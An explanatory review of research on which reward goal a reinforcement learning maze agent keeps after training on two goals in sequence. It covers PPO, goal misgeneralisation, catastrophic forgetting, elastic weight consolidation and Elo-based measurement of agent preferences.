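# Which goal a reinforcement learning agent keeps after training on two goals in sequence

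## The two-stage experiment and how preference is measured

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Developers often train one agent in several stages, with a different reward in each. An agent might first learn to reach a red diamond in a maze, then train in mazes where it is rewarded for reaching a blue cross. If it later enters a maze with both objects, it could go to either, and no settled theory predicts which.

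Brown and Young (May 2026) ran the only large experiment known to bear directly on which goal an agent keeps. They trained 298 small agents on mazes, many of them in two stages, and recorded which of two objects, a diamond or a cross, each agent reached first. Agents trained on the diamond and then the cross should prefer the cross if later training overwrites earlier training, and the diamond at least some of the time if early goals persist. The outcome may also depend on how much the two objects have in common, or on chance and local habits of movement. The other evidence comes from research on forgetting, on transfer between tasks and on agents that pick up unintended goals, and it applies to two-stage agents only by inference.

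A stage is one continuous period of training with a fixed reward. The first goal is the object that brings reward in the first stage, and the second goal is the one that brings reward in the second. In a two-object test, the agent moves about a maze containing two objects, with learning turned off, and the experimenters record which object it reaches first. An agent's preference is how often it reaches one object before the other, whether or not it has inner wants.

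### Policies, weights and PPO

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. In every situation, it assigns a probability to each available action. A maze agent's policy takes a picture of the maze and outputs four probabilities, one for each direction. The reward is the number the agent receives after each move, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

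In Brown and Young's agents, the policy is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns the pixels of the picture into the four probabilities. The network has 4.8 million adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes only these. No separate set of weights preserves the first goal while the agent learns the second, so any update that improves the search for blue crosses may also change how the agent responds to red diamonds.

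*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the policy gradient, the basic method for adjusting the network's weights. The algorithm estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the expected reward, then shifts the weights in the direction that increases it. In effect, moves that turned out well become more likely in response to pictures that the network processes similarly.

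Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used version of this method. Schulman and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) to prevent a single batch of experience from changing the policy too much. PPO divides the new probability of an action by the old one. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the score that PPO maximises. Brown and Young set the band at 0.8 to 1.2. If an agent moved left with probability 0.30 and the move went better than expected, raising that probability to 0.36 improves the score, but raising it further adds nothing until the agent has collected new experience.

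To judge whether an action turned out better than expected, PPO needs an estimate of the return the agent can expect from a given situation. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, in practice, PPO gets this estimate from a learned value function. The critic is the part of the network that computes the estimate, and the actor is the part that picks actions. In Brown and Young's agents, the actor and critic share all the layers that process the picture and separate only at the final step.

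PPO limits how much the policy changes from one update to the next, but not how far it moves from the policy the agent had at the end of the first stage. Brown and Young list 256 moves per round of experience in their settings, so a stage of 3 million moves would contain roughly 11,700 rounds if the agent plays one maze at a time. Over that many rounds, small changes can add up to a complete change of behaviour, and PPO has no mechanism for preserving the first goal.

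### Goal misgeneralisation

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. An agent can learn such a goal even when the reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Langosco and colleagues' first example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training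 level, and the agent had learnt to go right.

The CoinRun agent competently achieved something no one had asked for. This differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and achieves nothing in particular.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The share needed varies with the environment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a range of proportions in three grid worlds. Under standard training, about 10% of levels had to distinguish the intended goal from its substitute in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. A small share of such levels can therefore correct a wrong goal, but an agent that never encounters one gets no correction.

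The CoinRun agents also suggest that a network may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, the actor moved it through and kept going right. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were parts of one network and were trained together on the same reward.

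One of their experiments comes close to a two-object test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random positions in a maze, so that position could not serve as a clue. Then they put it in mazes with a yellow gem, which matched the old goal only in colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched it only in shape. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. These agents had only one stage of training, so the result concerns how a single goal extends to new objects and not how two goals compete.

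### Why the second stage leaves the question open

Each maze in the second stage contains a blue cross and no other object. One possible policy always heads for the blue cross. Another heads for a red diamond if there is one and for the blue cross otherwise. The two policies make the same moves and earn the same reward in every second-stage maze, so no amount of further training in these mazes can favour either one on the basis of reward. They behave differently only when a diamond and a cross appear together, which first happens in the two-object test.

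*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases of this sort, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a definition that makes the point exact. They take a goal to be a reward function and compare a true goal $R$ with a substitute, or proxy, $\tilde{R}$. A training level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

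$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in that level. Training in a non-distinguishing level never produces a signal against pursuing the proxy.

The definition also applies to two-stage training. Let $R$ reward the blue cross, and let $\tilde{R}$ reward both objects but give more for the diamond. In a maze that holds only a cross, the two functions give the same reward, so the level is non-distinguishing, as is every other maze in the second stage. An agent trained on a proxy that rewards only the diamond would wander in a maze without one and lose reward, so the second stage would train this behavior out. But second-stage reward alone cannot remove a mixed policy that goes to the diamond when it can and to the cross when it cannot.

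Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if informative levels are rare enough, a policy can be very nearly optimal in training and still pursue the proxy completely afterwards. They do not show how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues attribute the outcome mostly to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that earn the same reward. These tendencies are hard to derive from theory, so finding out which object a two-stage agent goes to requires an experiment.

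It is also unclear whether going to the diamond would be a mistake. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, so going to the end of the level instead was clearly wrong. In two-stage training, the designers reward both objects, but at different times. The reward is the same whether they meant the second stage to replace the first goal or to add a skill, but an agent that goes to the diamond has misgeneralised only if they meant to replace the goal.

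### What it can mean to keep a goal

Saying that an agent has kept its first goal may mean that it can still reach that goal. A maze containing only a red diamond would test this. Research on catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of performance on an earlier task after training on a later one, measures much the same thing.

The claim may also mean that the agent chooses the first goal over the second when both objects are in the maze. Being able to reach a goal does not imply choosing it, since an agent that easily finds red diamonds when they appear alone might still pass them by whenever a blue cross is present.

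The claim may instead be about resemblance. An agent first trained on a red diamond might go to red rings and blue diamonds more readily than an agent without that training, because they share a colour or a shape with its old goal. This can be true even if the agent always picks the blue cross over the red diamond. If the cross has become extremely attractive and the diamond remains mildly so, a direct choice between them will show only that the agent prefers the cross, but a choice between a red ring and a black ring may still reveal the effect of the first stage.

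Much of the apparent disagreement about whether goals survive comes from treating these claims as one. For instance, Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist rests mainly on resemblance, because they measured persistence by the first goal's colours and shapes across many objects.

### The mazes and the agents

Brown and Young's mazes are grids of 8 by 8 cells. Each cell is a wall with probability 0.2, and the generator discards any maze where the agent could not reach every open cell. The agent and the goal start in random open cells. The agent receives the whole maze as a 128 by 128 pixel colour image.

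The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other move. An episode lasts at most 200 moves. An agent that reaches the goal on its sixth move collects 0.5 in total, before any discount for delay, and one that never reaches it collects −20. The reward therefore favours short routes, and an agent that dawdles between two objects earns less.

The training goals are twelve objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Two goals can share a colour, a shape, both or neither, so the experimenters can study resemblance by changing one feature of a goal and keeping the other the same. Because the goal is placed at random, no corner or edge of the maze predicts its location, which removes the kind of clue that misled the CoinRun agent. The agent can identify the goal only by its colour and shape.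 The colours are not quite equivalent, however, because the walls are also black.

Each stage consists of 3 million moves of training with PPO. The first stage starts from random weights, and the second continues from the weights the first produced. Brown and Young trained 108 agents without distractors, which are objects placed in the maze during training that bring no reward. Twelve of these agents had one stage, with one agent for each object, and 96 had two stages. Twelve objects allow 144 ordered sequences, counting an object followed by itself, so the 96 agents are a large but incomplete sample of the possible sequences. The other 190 agents trained with distractors in one or two stages.

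The one-stage agents serve as a comparison. If an agent trained on the red diamond and then on the blue cross goes to blue diamonds, the first stage might be the cause, but diamonds might also be easy for this kind of network to pick out, or the colour blue might fully explain the behaviour. Testing an agent trained only on the blue cross shows how much of the behaviour occurs without the first stage.

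Distractors reduce the ambiguity described above. When a worthless object is in the maze, each move towards it incurs a penalty of 0.1 and brings the agent no closer to any reward, so training favours policies that ignore that object. For all other objects, the ambiguity remains unchanged. The 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors are therefore the cleanest test of what happens when the reward does not determine the choice.

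For the two-object tests, Brown and Young added a colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, none of which appears as a goal in training. The resulting four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 different pairs. Every agent faced every pair for 100 episodes, or 27,600 episodes per agent and about 8.2 million for the whole experiment.

Only one of the 276 pairs sets an agent's first goal directly against its second. Each agent was tested on that pair for 100 episodes, which is enough to tell a strong preference from a weak one but not to detect small differences. If the true rate is one half, the observed share will often be off by about five percentage points. The other 275 pairs show how the agent treats objects that it never had to choose between and, in most cases, never trained on. Most of the data therefore bear on resemblance, and only indirectly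 on ability, since the maze always contains a second object. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, which matters if chance determines which goal an agent keeps.

### From choices to Elo scores

A table of 276 results for each of 298 agents is hard to read. Brown and Young condensed it with Elo scores, a system that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised to rate chess players. Here the objects take the place of the players, and each two-object test is a match between them. Every object receives a score $V$ for a given agent, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent reaches one object before the other:

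$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

If the red diamond's score is 200 points higher than the blue ring's, the exponent is −0.5, and 10 to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316. Dividing 1 by 1 + 0.316 gives about 0.76, so the agent should reach the diamond first in about 76% of the episodes that end at one of the two. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

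Differences in Elo score add up, so the scores can only describe preferences that are consistent with each other. If the diamond leads the ring by 200 points and the ring leads the black plus by another 200, the diamond must lead the plus by 400, and the agent should reach the diamond before the plus about 91% of the time. But an agent could favour the diamond over the ring, the ring over the plus and the plus over the diamond, and no set of Elo scores can represent such a cycle.

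Some episodes end with the agent at neither object. Brown and Young treat this outcome as a third competitor called "no goal". They compare the outcomes two at a time, leaving out episodes that ended in the third. Suppose that in 100 episodes an agent reaches object A first 60 times, object B first 20 times and neither 20 times. Then A beats B in 60 of 80 cases and "no goal" in 60 of 80, and B ties with "no goal" at 20 each. On these results alone, A would score about 191, and B and "no goal" would both score 0. The full fitting procedure uses all 276 pairs and finds the scores that best match all the comparisons together.

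Adding the same number to every Elo score doesn't change the predictions, so the scale needs a fixed point. Brown and Young set "no goal" to zero. A positive score then means that an agent reaches the object more readily than it ends an episode without reaching either object, and a negative score means the opposite. Scores are often negative on average because most agents leave most objects alone. However, an agent may reach neither object because it has no tendency to approach them or because it got stuck on the way. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent has a different goal or has failed in capability, a distinction made by Langosco and colleagues.

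To measure the effect of a single feature, Brown and Young average the scores of all objects that have it. The score for red is the average over the six red objects, and the score for diamond is the average over the four diamonds. Every shape occurs once in every colour, so differences in shape do not distort a comparison of red with blue.

Averaging by feature describes an agent well only if colour and shape contribute separately. An agent that cared about red diamonds, but no other red objects or diamonds, would get misleading, modest scores for both red and diamonds. Brown and Young's results allow a check on this, because they fitted each agent's choices once with a free value for each of the 24 objects and once with values for only the ten features, adding up colour and shape. They measured the mismatch with the observed choices using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.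 It was 0.092 with object values, 0.125 with feature values and 0.368 for a model that gives every outcome the same probability. The feature values thus achieve about 88% of the improvement over that baseline that object values achieve. Averaging by feature loses some information, but for most purposes it is a fair description of these agents. Brown and Young's predictive model, latent policy gradients, builds on the same additive assumption.

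### How coherent the preferences are

Scores can be fitted to any table of results, even random ones, so Brown and Young tested whether the scores predict choices left out of the fitting. For each agent, they divided the 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three and predicted the results in the fourth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.73% of the pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

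The 89.73% figure leaves out near-ties, the pairs in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points, so it gives no information about pairs where the agent had no clear leaning. Leaving them out is reasonable because the direction of a difference between 51% and 49% means very little. But the cut-off is low for samples of 100 episodes. If an agent were indifferent between two objects and reached one of them in every episode, chance alone would often produce a gap of ten points or more. Some of the remaining pairs must therefore be noise that no method could predict, and the agents' true consistency may be somewhat higher than 89.73%.

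The predicted probabilities differed from the observed ones by about nine percentage points on average. The mean squared error was 0.034, but it would have been below 0.01 if every error had been nine points, so the predictions from the scores must have been far off for a minority of pairs.

The test checks consistency across pairings of familiar objects. Each object appears in 23 pairs, and about 17 of them were available for fitting at any one time, so the scores already contained considerable information about both objects in each pair to be predicted. The result shows that an agent that favours an object in some pairings tends to favour it in others. This consistency makes it reasonable to speak of an agent's preferences and to ask whether a first stage of training has shifted them.

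A measured preference does not show that the agent represents a goal internally or plans a route to it, because a simple reflex could produce the same scores. If the agent tends to move strongly toward red patches in the picture and weakly toward blue ones, it will reach red objects first in most mazes, and its choices will fit an orderly ranking even if nothing in the network represents a goal. The ranking also describes behaviour in small mazes with two objects, and it might change in larger mazes or with five objects.

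Langosco and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion for goal-directed behaviour, which they took from earlier work by Orseau and others. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were trying to reach some location and if it were a "device", a fixed rule that links what is directly in front of it to a move. They tried the criterion on paths they had constructed in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. They acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments and depends on a prior list of possible goals, which is hard to draw up. An Elo score needs no such list, but it does not compare the agent with a device, so a high score is compatible with either explanation.

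## The view that the later goal overwrites the earlier one

The simplest prediction about a two-stage agent is that it will go to the object that brought reward most recently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, mention this as the naive expectation for agents that behave coherently outside their training. A serious argument for it is that neural networks often lose earlier abilities when they train on something new, and an agent trained without distractors never encounters its first goal during the second stage.

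The cognitive scientists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. The network learnt these readily, but after a single round of the new training it no longer answered the old problems correctly. Its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 also got worse at first, even though these problems were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

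### How training on one task damages another

Unlike a lookup table, which stores each fact separately, a neural network uses the same weights for different tasks, so an update for one task can affect another. This effect is called interference, and it can be harmful or helpful.

A short calculation shows which it will be. Let $L_1$ be the loss on the first task, a number that measures how badly the network performs it. For a maze agent, this could be the negative of its expected return in mazes with a red diamond. The gradient $g_1$ lists how fast $L_1$ rises as each weight increases. $L_2$ and $g_2$ are the loss and gradient for the second task. Training on the second task changes the weights $w$ by $-\eta g_2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the first task's loss changes by about

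$$L_1(w - \eta g_2) - L_1(w) \approx -\eta \, (g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

The dot product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The update for the second task also improves the first task if this sum is positive, and makes it worse if the sum is negative.

Suppose a network has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and the first task's loss is $(a + b - 3)^2$. This loss is 1 and its gradient is (−2, −2), so raising either weight slightly would lower the loss. Suppose the second task's loss is $a^2$, with gradient (2, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is −4, so for a step of size 0.01 on the second task, the formula predicts that the first task's loss will rise by 0.04. The step lowers $a$ to 0.98, and the first task's loss becomes 1.0404, very close to the predicted 1.04.

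If the second task's loss is $(a - b - 1)^2$ instead, its gradient is (−2, 2), and the dot product with the first task's gradient is zero. The update raises $a$ to 1.02 and lowers $b$ to 0.98, but their sum is still 2, so the first task's loss is still exactly 1.

When a network has fully learnt the first task, $g_1$ is close to zero, but this protects the first task only briefly. For example, if training on $a^2$ starts from $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, where the first task's loss is zero, and uses a step size of 0.1, the first update takes $a$ to 1.6 and raises the first task's loss to 0.16. $g_1$ is then no longer zero, and the second update raises the loss to about 0.52. Further training takes $a$ towards 0 and the first task's loss towards 4.

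The network could have learned both tasks, since both losses are zero at $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, and training on the two tasks together would reach these values. Training on the second task alone never reaches them, because its loss doesn't depend on $b$. Likewise, a mixed policy would succeed in both maze stages, but second-stage reward does nothing to maintain the part that deals with diamonds.

### What reinforcement learning adds

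The type of algorithm determines how long an agent keeps learning from old experience. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns from moves made with the current policy and then discards them. In Brown and Young's settings, PPO goes over each round of moves ten times in batches of 64, making 40 small updates per round. The second stage has roughly 11,700 rounds, or nearly half a million updates. Without distractors, none of these updates uses a picture of the first goal.

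Off-policy algorithms can learn from moves that an earlier policy made. They usually keep these moves in a replay buffer and draw samples from it for each update. When the buffer is full, new moves displace the oldest. As long as the buffer holds moves from the first task, each update includes some of that task's gradient, which counteracts the harm from the second task.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) points out that PPO cannot simply add a replay buffer. The stored actions would come from outdated policies, so gradients computed from them might not improve the current one.

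If the second stage is long enough, a buffer delays the loss of old data but doesn't prevent it. Suppose Brown and Young had used an off-policy algorithm with a buffer that held a million moves. At the start of the second stage, the buffer would contain only first-stage moves. Their share would fall steadily to zero over the next million moves, and the agent would then train for two million more moves without any first-stage data.

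### Four parking tasks in sequence

Nolle and colleagues tested whether some classes of algorithm forget less than others. They trained a simulated car to park in perpendicular spaces, diagonal spaces at 25°, diagonal spaces at 50° and parallel spaces. The four tasks differed only in the angle of the spaces, and the researchers expected them to be very similar. Each episode had one target space and ended when the car parked, crashed or ran out of time.

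The researchers compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC) and Drama. SAC is off-policy and had a replay buffer of one million samples. Drama first learns a model of how the environment behaves and then trains a PPO agent inside that model. The researchers tuned the settings and the reward for perpendicular parking and used them unchanged for the other tasks, as if they did not know which tasks would come next. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps per task and measured its success rate on all four tasks throughout training. The results are averages over five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama.

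After the first switch, from perpendicular to 25° spaces, PPO and Drama improved on the new task and their success at perpendicular parking fell drastically. SAC's success at perpendicular parking didn't begin to fall until about step 1.25 million, well into the third task.

The size of SAC's buffer may explain this delay. The buffer filled at step 1 million, and new samples then began to replace those from perpendicular parking. If the agent stored one sample per step, half of the perpendicular samples were gone by step 1.25 million, and the rest made up a quarter of the buffer. All of them would have been gone by step 1.5 million. SAC differs from PPO in more than its buffer, so the timing of SAC's decline is better evidence for this explanation than the comparison between the two algorithms. Nolle and colleagues did not vary the buffer's size, which would have tested the explanation directly.

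For PPO, they also calculated backward transfer, the change in performance on an earlier task between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. Averaged over the first three tasks, it was −0.904. If performance here means the success rate, as in their learning curves, PPO's average success rate on these tasks, which it had once mastered, fell by about 90 percentage points, to at most about 10%.

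To test whether the agents lacked the capacity for four tasks, the researchers trained new agents on all four mixed together, picking one at random for each episode. Over 2 million steps, each task received about as much training as before. All three algorithms reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on a single task. The networks could therefore represent all four skills at once, and the forgetting came from the order of training. In the two-weight example too, some values suit both tasks, but training on the second task alone doesn't find them.

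When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order and began with parallel parking, PPO and Drama again forgot after each switch, and SAC again retained earlier skills while its buffer contained enough old samples. But all the agents did worse on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks than agents trained on those tasks alone. The researchers suggest that learning parallel parking first introduced a bias that made later tasks harder. If so, a first stage can affect what an agent learns next even when the agent loses the first skill, which would not be expected if later training simply overwrote earlier training.

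This result is hard to interpret because none of the algorithms learnt parallel parking well. Even with twice the training, PPO succeeded only about 60% of the time. The reward depended partly on the car's heading, so a car facing the opposite way from the target had to turn 180° to earn the full reward, even though parking in either direction would have been acceptable. PPO mastered the task only after the researchers changed the reward and retuned the settings. The bias in the reversed sequence may therefore come from training on a poorly designed reward, and might not appear if the agent learnt its first task properly.

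### Protecting the important weights

If forgetting happens because training moves weights that an old task needs, holding those weights in place should reduce it. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the loss of the new task $L_T$:

$$L(w) = L_T(w) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

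Here $w_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the old task, $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the network's behaviour on that task is to a change in the weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for a given change is larger for weights that matter more to the old task.

Nolle and colleagues added EWC to PPO, and the best of the settings they tried improved backward transfer from −0.904 to −0.764, reducing forgetting by about 15%. This fits the idea that changes to important weights cause some of the forgetting, but most of the forgetting remained. At the highest value of $\lambda$ they tried, the agents also benefited less from earlier training when they started new tasks.

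The two-weight example shows one reason why such a penalty may achieve little. The weights again start at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and the new loss is $a^2$. With suitable choices of $\lambda$ and the importances, the penalty is $(a - 2)^2 + (b - 1)^2$. The total is lowest at $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, where both tasks have a loss of 1. Because the penalty treats each weight separately, it limits the fall in $a$ but never raises $b$ to make up for it. The result is a compromise between the tasks, although other weights would solve both.

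Forgetting may be harder to prevent in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where a network trains on examples with known answers. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, notes that researchers who test methods for reducing forgetting in both settings tend to find them less effective in reinforcement learning. Forgetting also occurs in much larger models. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports it across several reinforcement learning methods in models that process images and text.

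### A general definition of forgetting

These experiments define forgetting as a fall in performance on an earlier task. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that performance only partly measures forgetting. A learner may lose information that its current task doesn't require without its score changing. It may also change its beliefs for good reasons without losing anything.

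Their definition starts from the predictions the learner makes now. A copy of the learner then generates data from its own predictions and trains on them for $k$ updates. Such data contain nothing the learner did not already have, so if its predictions change on average, it must have lost something. The propensity to forget at time $t$ is the size of that change:

$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\left(q \,\|\, q_k^*\right)$$

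In this formula, $q$ is the distribution of predictions before the imagined training, $q_k^*$ is the average distribution after it, and $D$ is a measure of the difference between them, such as KL divergence.

A learner that estimates how often a coin lands heads by counting flips has seen seven heads and three tails, so it predicts heads with probability 0.7. If it imagines one more flip, it gets heads 70% of the time and revises its estimate to 8/11. Otherwise it gets tails and revises it to 7/11. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how often they occur, is again 0.7. Because this average matches its current prediction, the learner updates on every flip without forgetting. Sanati and colleagues prove that any learner that follows the rules of Bayesian probability exactly meets this condition. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, does not, and they found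 some forgetting in every type of deep learning they tested, even where the task never changed.

When they trained a small network on two classification tasks in sequence, its propensity to forget rose sharply at the switch. They also varied the size of the replay buffer in a DQN agent, an off-policy learner, as it learnt to balance a pole on a cart. Forgetting was high and unstable with small buffers and lower with larger ones, but it rose again to a moderate level with very large buffers, which they attribute to training on outdated moves. This agrees with Nolle and colleagues' explanation of why SAC kept the earlier goal for longer, although the pole-balancing agent had only one task.

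The definition supports the expectation that a change of goal will disrupt what an agent has learnt, but it covers any loss of earlier behaviour, whatever the cause. In one thought experiment, Sanati and colleagues count it as forgetting when someone swaps the labels attached to a perfectly trained classifier's outputs without changing its weights. A maze agent that navigates as well as before but heads for a different object would presumably also count as having forgotten.

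### Lost skill or changed preference

Predicting which object a two-stage agent will choose requires knowing what it has lost. Suppose an agent trained on red diamonds and then on blue crosses enters a maze that contains only a diamond. If it never reaches the diamond, its return does not show whether it has lost its ability to navigate or only its tendency to approach diamonds. Putting a blue cross in the same maze would help distinguish the two, since an agent that goes straight to the cross can still navigate.

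In the parking study, lost skill is the more natural explanation. Each episode had only one target space, so the car had no other space to prefer. Different angles also require different steering, especially in parallel parking, so training on one manoeuvre could make the car worse at another.

The maze stages have much more in common, since only the look of the goal changes. Updates that improve the agent's routes to blue crosses should tend to improve its routes to red diamonds too. The two gradients in the formula probably point in similar directions for navigation weights, but may conflict for weights that respond to colour and shape. Brown and Young did not report these gradients, so this is a conjecture.

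The learning curves give this view some support. For the agents whose curves are shown, the reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered rapidly. An agent that had to relearn navigation from scratch would probably have needed much longer. In some sequences the reward didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already approached after the first stage. The second stage seems mostly to redirect an existing navigation skill to a new object.

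The similarity of the two maze tasks does not guarantee that forgetting will be mild. The first two parking tasks were also similar, and PPO forgot the first almost as soon as it began training on the second. How task similarity affects forgetting in general is unsettled. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found no significant independent effect of task similarity on forgetting in simple agents that learnt routes through graphs.

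Severe forgetting could still decide which goal wins. If an agent has learnt the second task but no longer approaches red diamonds even when they are alone, it will almost always reach the blue cross first. But the second goal can also win when the agent has forgotten very little, so its winning does not imply severe forgetting.

Suppose the red diamond has an Elo score of 800 after the first stage, with "no goal" at zero. The agent would reach the diamond in about 99% of episodes where the only alternative is to reach nothing. After the second stage, the diamond's score has fallen to 400 and the blue cross's has risen to 600. The agent would still reach a lone diamond about 91% of the time, so a researcher who measured only performance on the old task would report little forgetting. But in a direct choice, the agent would reach the cross first in about 76% of the episodes that end at one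 of the two. If the diamond's score had fallen only to 700, performance on the old task would have looked almost the same, but the agent would have chosen the diamond over the cross about 64% of the time.

Studies of forgetting therefore settle the question only if performance on the first goal collapses in the mazes as it did in the parking tasks. Brown and Young did not test their agents in mazes containing only the first goal, so it is unknown whether performance collapses there. They also give no overall count of how often the agents chose the second goal over the first when both were present.

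They report that a version of their model without the first training stage predicts the agents' choices clearly worse than one that includes it. This counts against the strongest form of the view, in which the last stage alone determines what an agent pursues. Agents may still pick the second goal in most direct choices between the two.

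## The view that the earlier goal persists and shapes what is learnt next

Brown and Young found that their agents' preferences after the second stage of training depended on the first goal as well as the second. The agents still valued the first goal's colour and shape. If the second stage had erased what the agents learnt in the first, those with the same second goal would have ended up with much the same preferences whatever their first goal had been. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learnt less about the feature that was new in the second goal.

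Brown and Young built the two-stage agents by training one agent on each of the twelve objects, copying each agent eight times and training each copy on a different second goal. The one-stage agents are therefore identical to the two-stage agents before their second stage. All the second goals were red or black. Blue goals seemed unnecessary because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the picture, so results for blue should mirror those for red.

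In 48 of the 96 sequences, the two goals have nothing in common. They share only a colour in 24 and only a shape in 16. In the remaining eight, the same object is the goal in both stages.

### What remains of the first goal

One agent was trained first with a blue diamond as its goal and then with a red cross. The mazes in the second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, but after 3 million moves in them, the agent still preferred both much more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It had also come to value crosses.

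This comparison alone does not show that the blue diamond was responsible, because the two-stage agent had trained for twice as long, and any first goal might have made it readier to approach unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young therefore also compared agents whose first goals differed in a single feature. To measure the effect of blue, for example, they compared this agent's score for blue objects with the scores of agents that had trained on a black or a red diamond before the red cross. They did the same for every feature that appeared only in the first goal. On average, agents trained on such a feature valued it much more than the control agents did, whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

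The red diamond is an imperfect control. Replacing the blue diamond with it removes blue from the training, but also gives both goals the same colour, which reduces the number of distinct features in the sequence from four to three. Brown and Young found that agents trained on more distinct features pursue more objects in general, so this reduction may explain part of the gap in the score for blue. The black diamond does not have this problem, because a black diamond followed by a red cross still has four distinct features.

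Agents whose training had covered more features had a higher average score over all features, although most agents still left most objects alone. This is evidence against overwriting, because if the second goal simply replaced the first, an agent trained on two unrelated objects would pursue no more objects than one trained on the same object twice.

These comparisons measure persistence against control agents, so they do not show how much of the original preference survived or which goal the agent would choose. Suppose blue objects average 100 points in agents that first trained on blue, and −300 in the controls. The first stage has clearly had a lasting effect. But if blue averaged 500 before the second stage and red averages 600 after it, the agent has lost much of its preference for blue and would usually go to red objects instead.

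### A shared feature gains value and a new one loses it

The first stage also affects what the agent learns in the second. An agent trained only on a red cross strongly prefers crosses to red objects, while one trained only on a red diamond strongly prefers red objects and shows little preference for diamonds. When Brown and Young trained a copy of the red-diamond agent on the red cross, its preference for red grew stronger. It valued crosses far less than the agent trained only on the red cross did, even though both had trained on the red cross for 3 million moves.

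The same pattern appeared across the other sequences. Agents valued a feature more if both goals had it than if only the second did. This is unsurprising, since a shared feature gets twice as much training.

Agents also valued the new feature of the second goal much less when the two goals shared their other feature than when they had nothing in common. This inhibition is more informative than the strengthening, because the amount of training cannot explain it. Both groups had first stages of the same length and trained on the new feature for the same number of moves.

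A likely explanation is that an agent that already approaches red objects reaches most red crosses from the start of the second stage, so it gains little by learning their shape. This fits the learning curves in which the reward did not drop when the goal changed.

Because of inhibition, training on even the most recent goal can produce only a weak preference for one of its features. Suppose an agent trains on a red diamond, then on a red cross, and then enters a maze with a blue cross and a red ring. It might well go to the ring, even though every reward in its last 3 million moves came from a cross.

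### When the order of the stages matters

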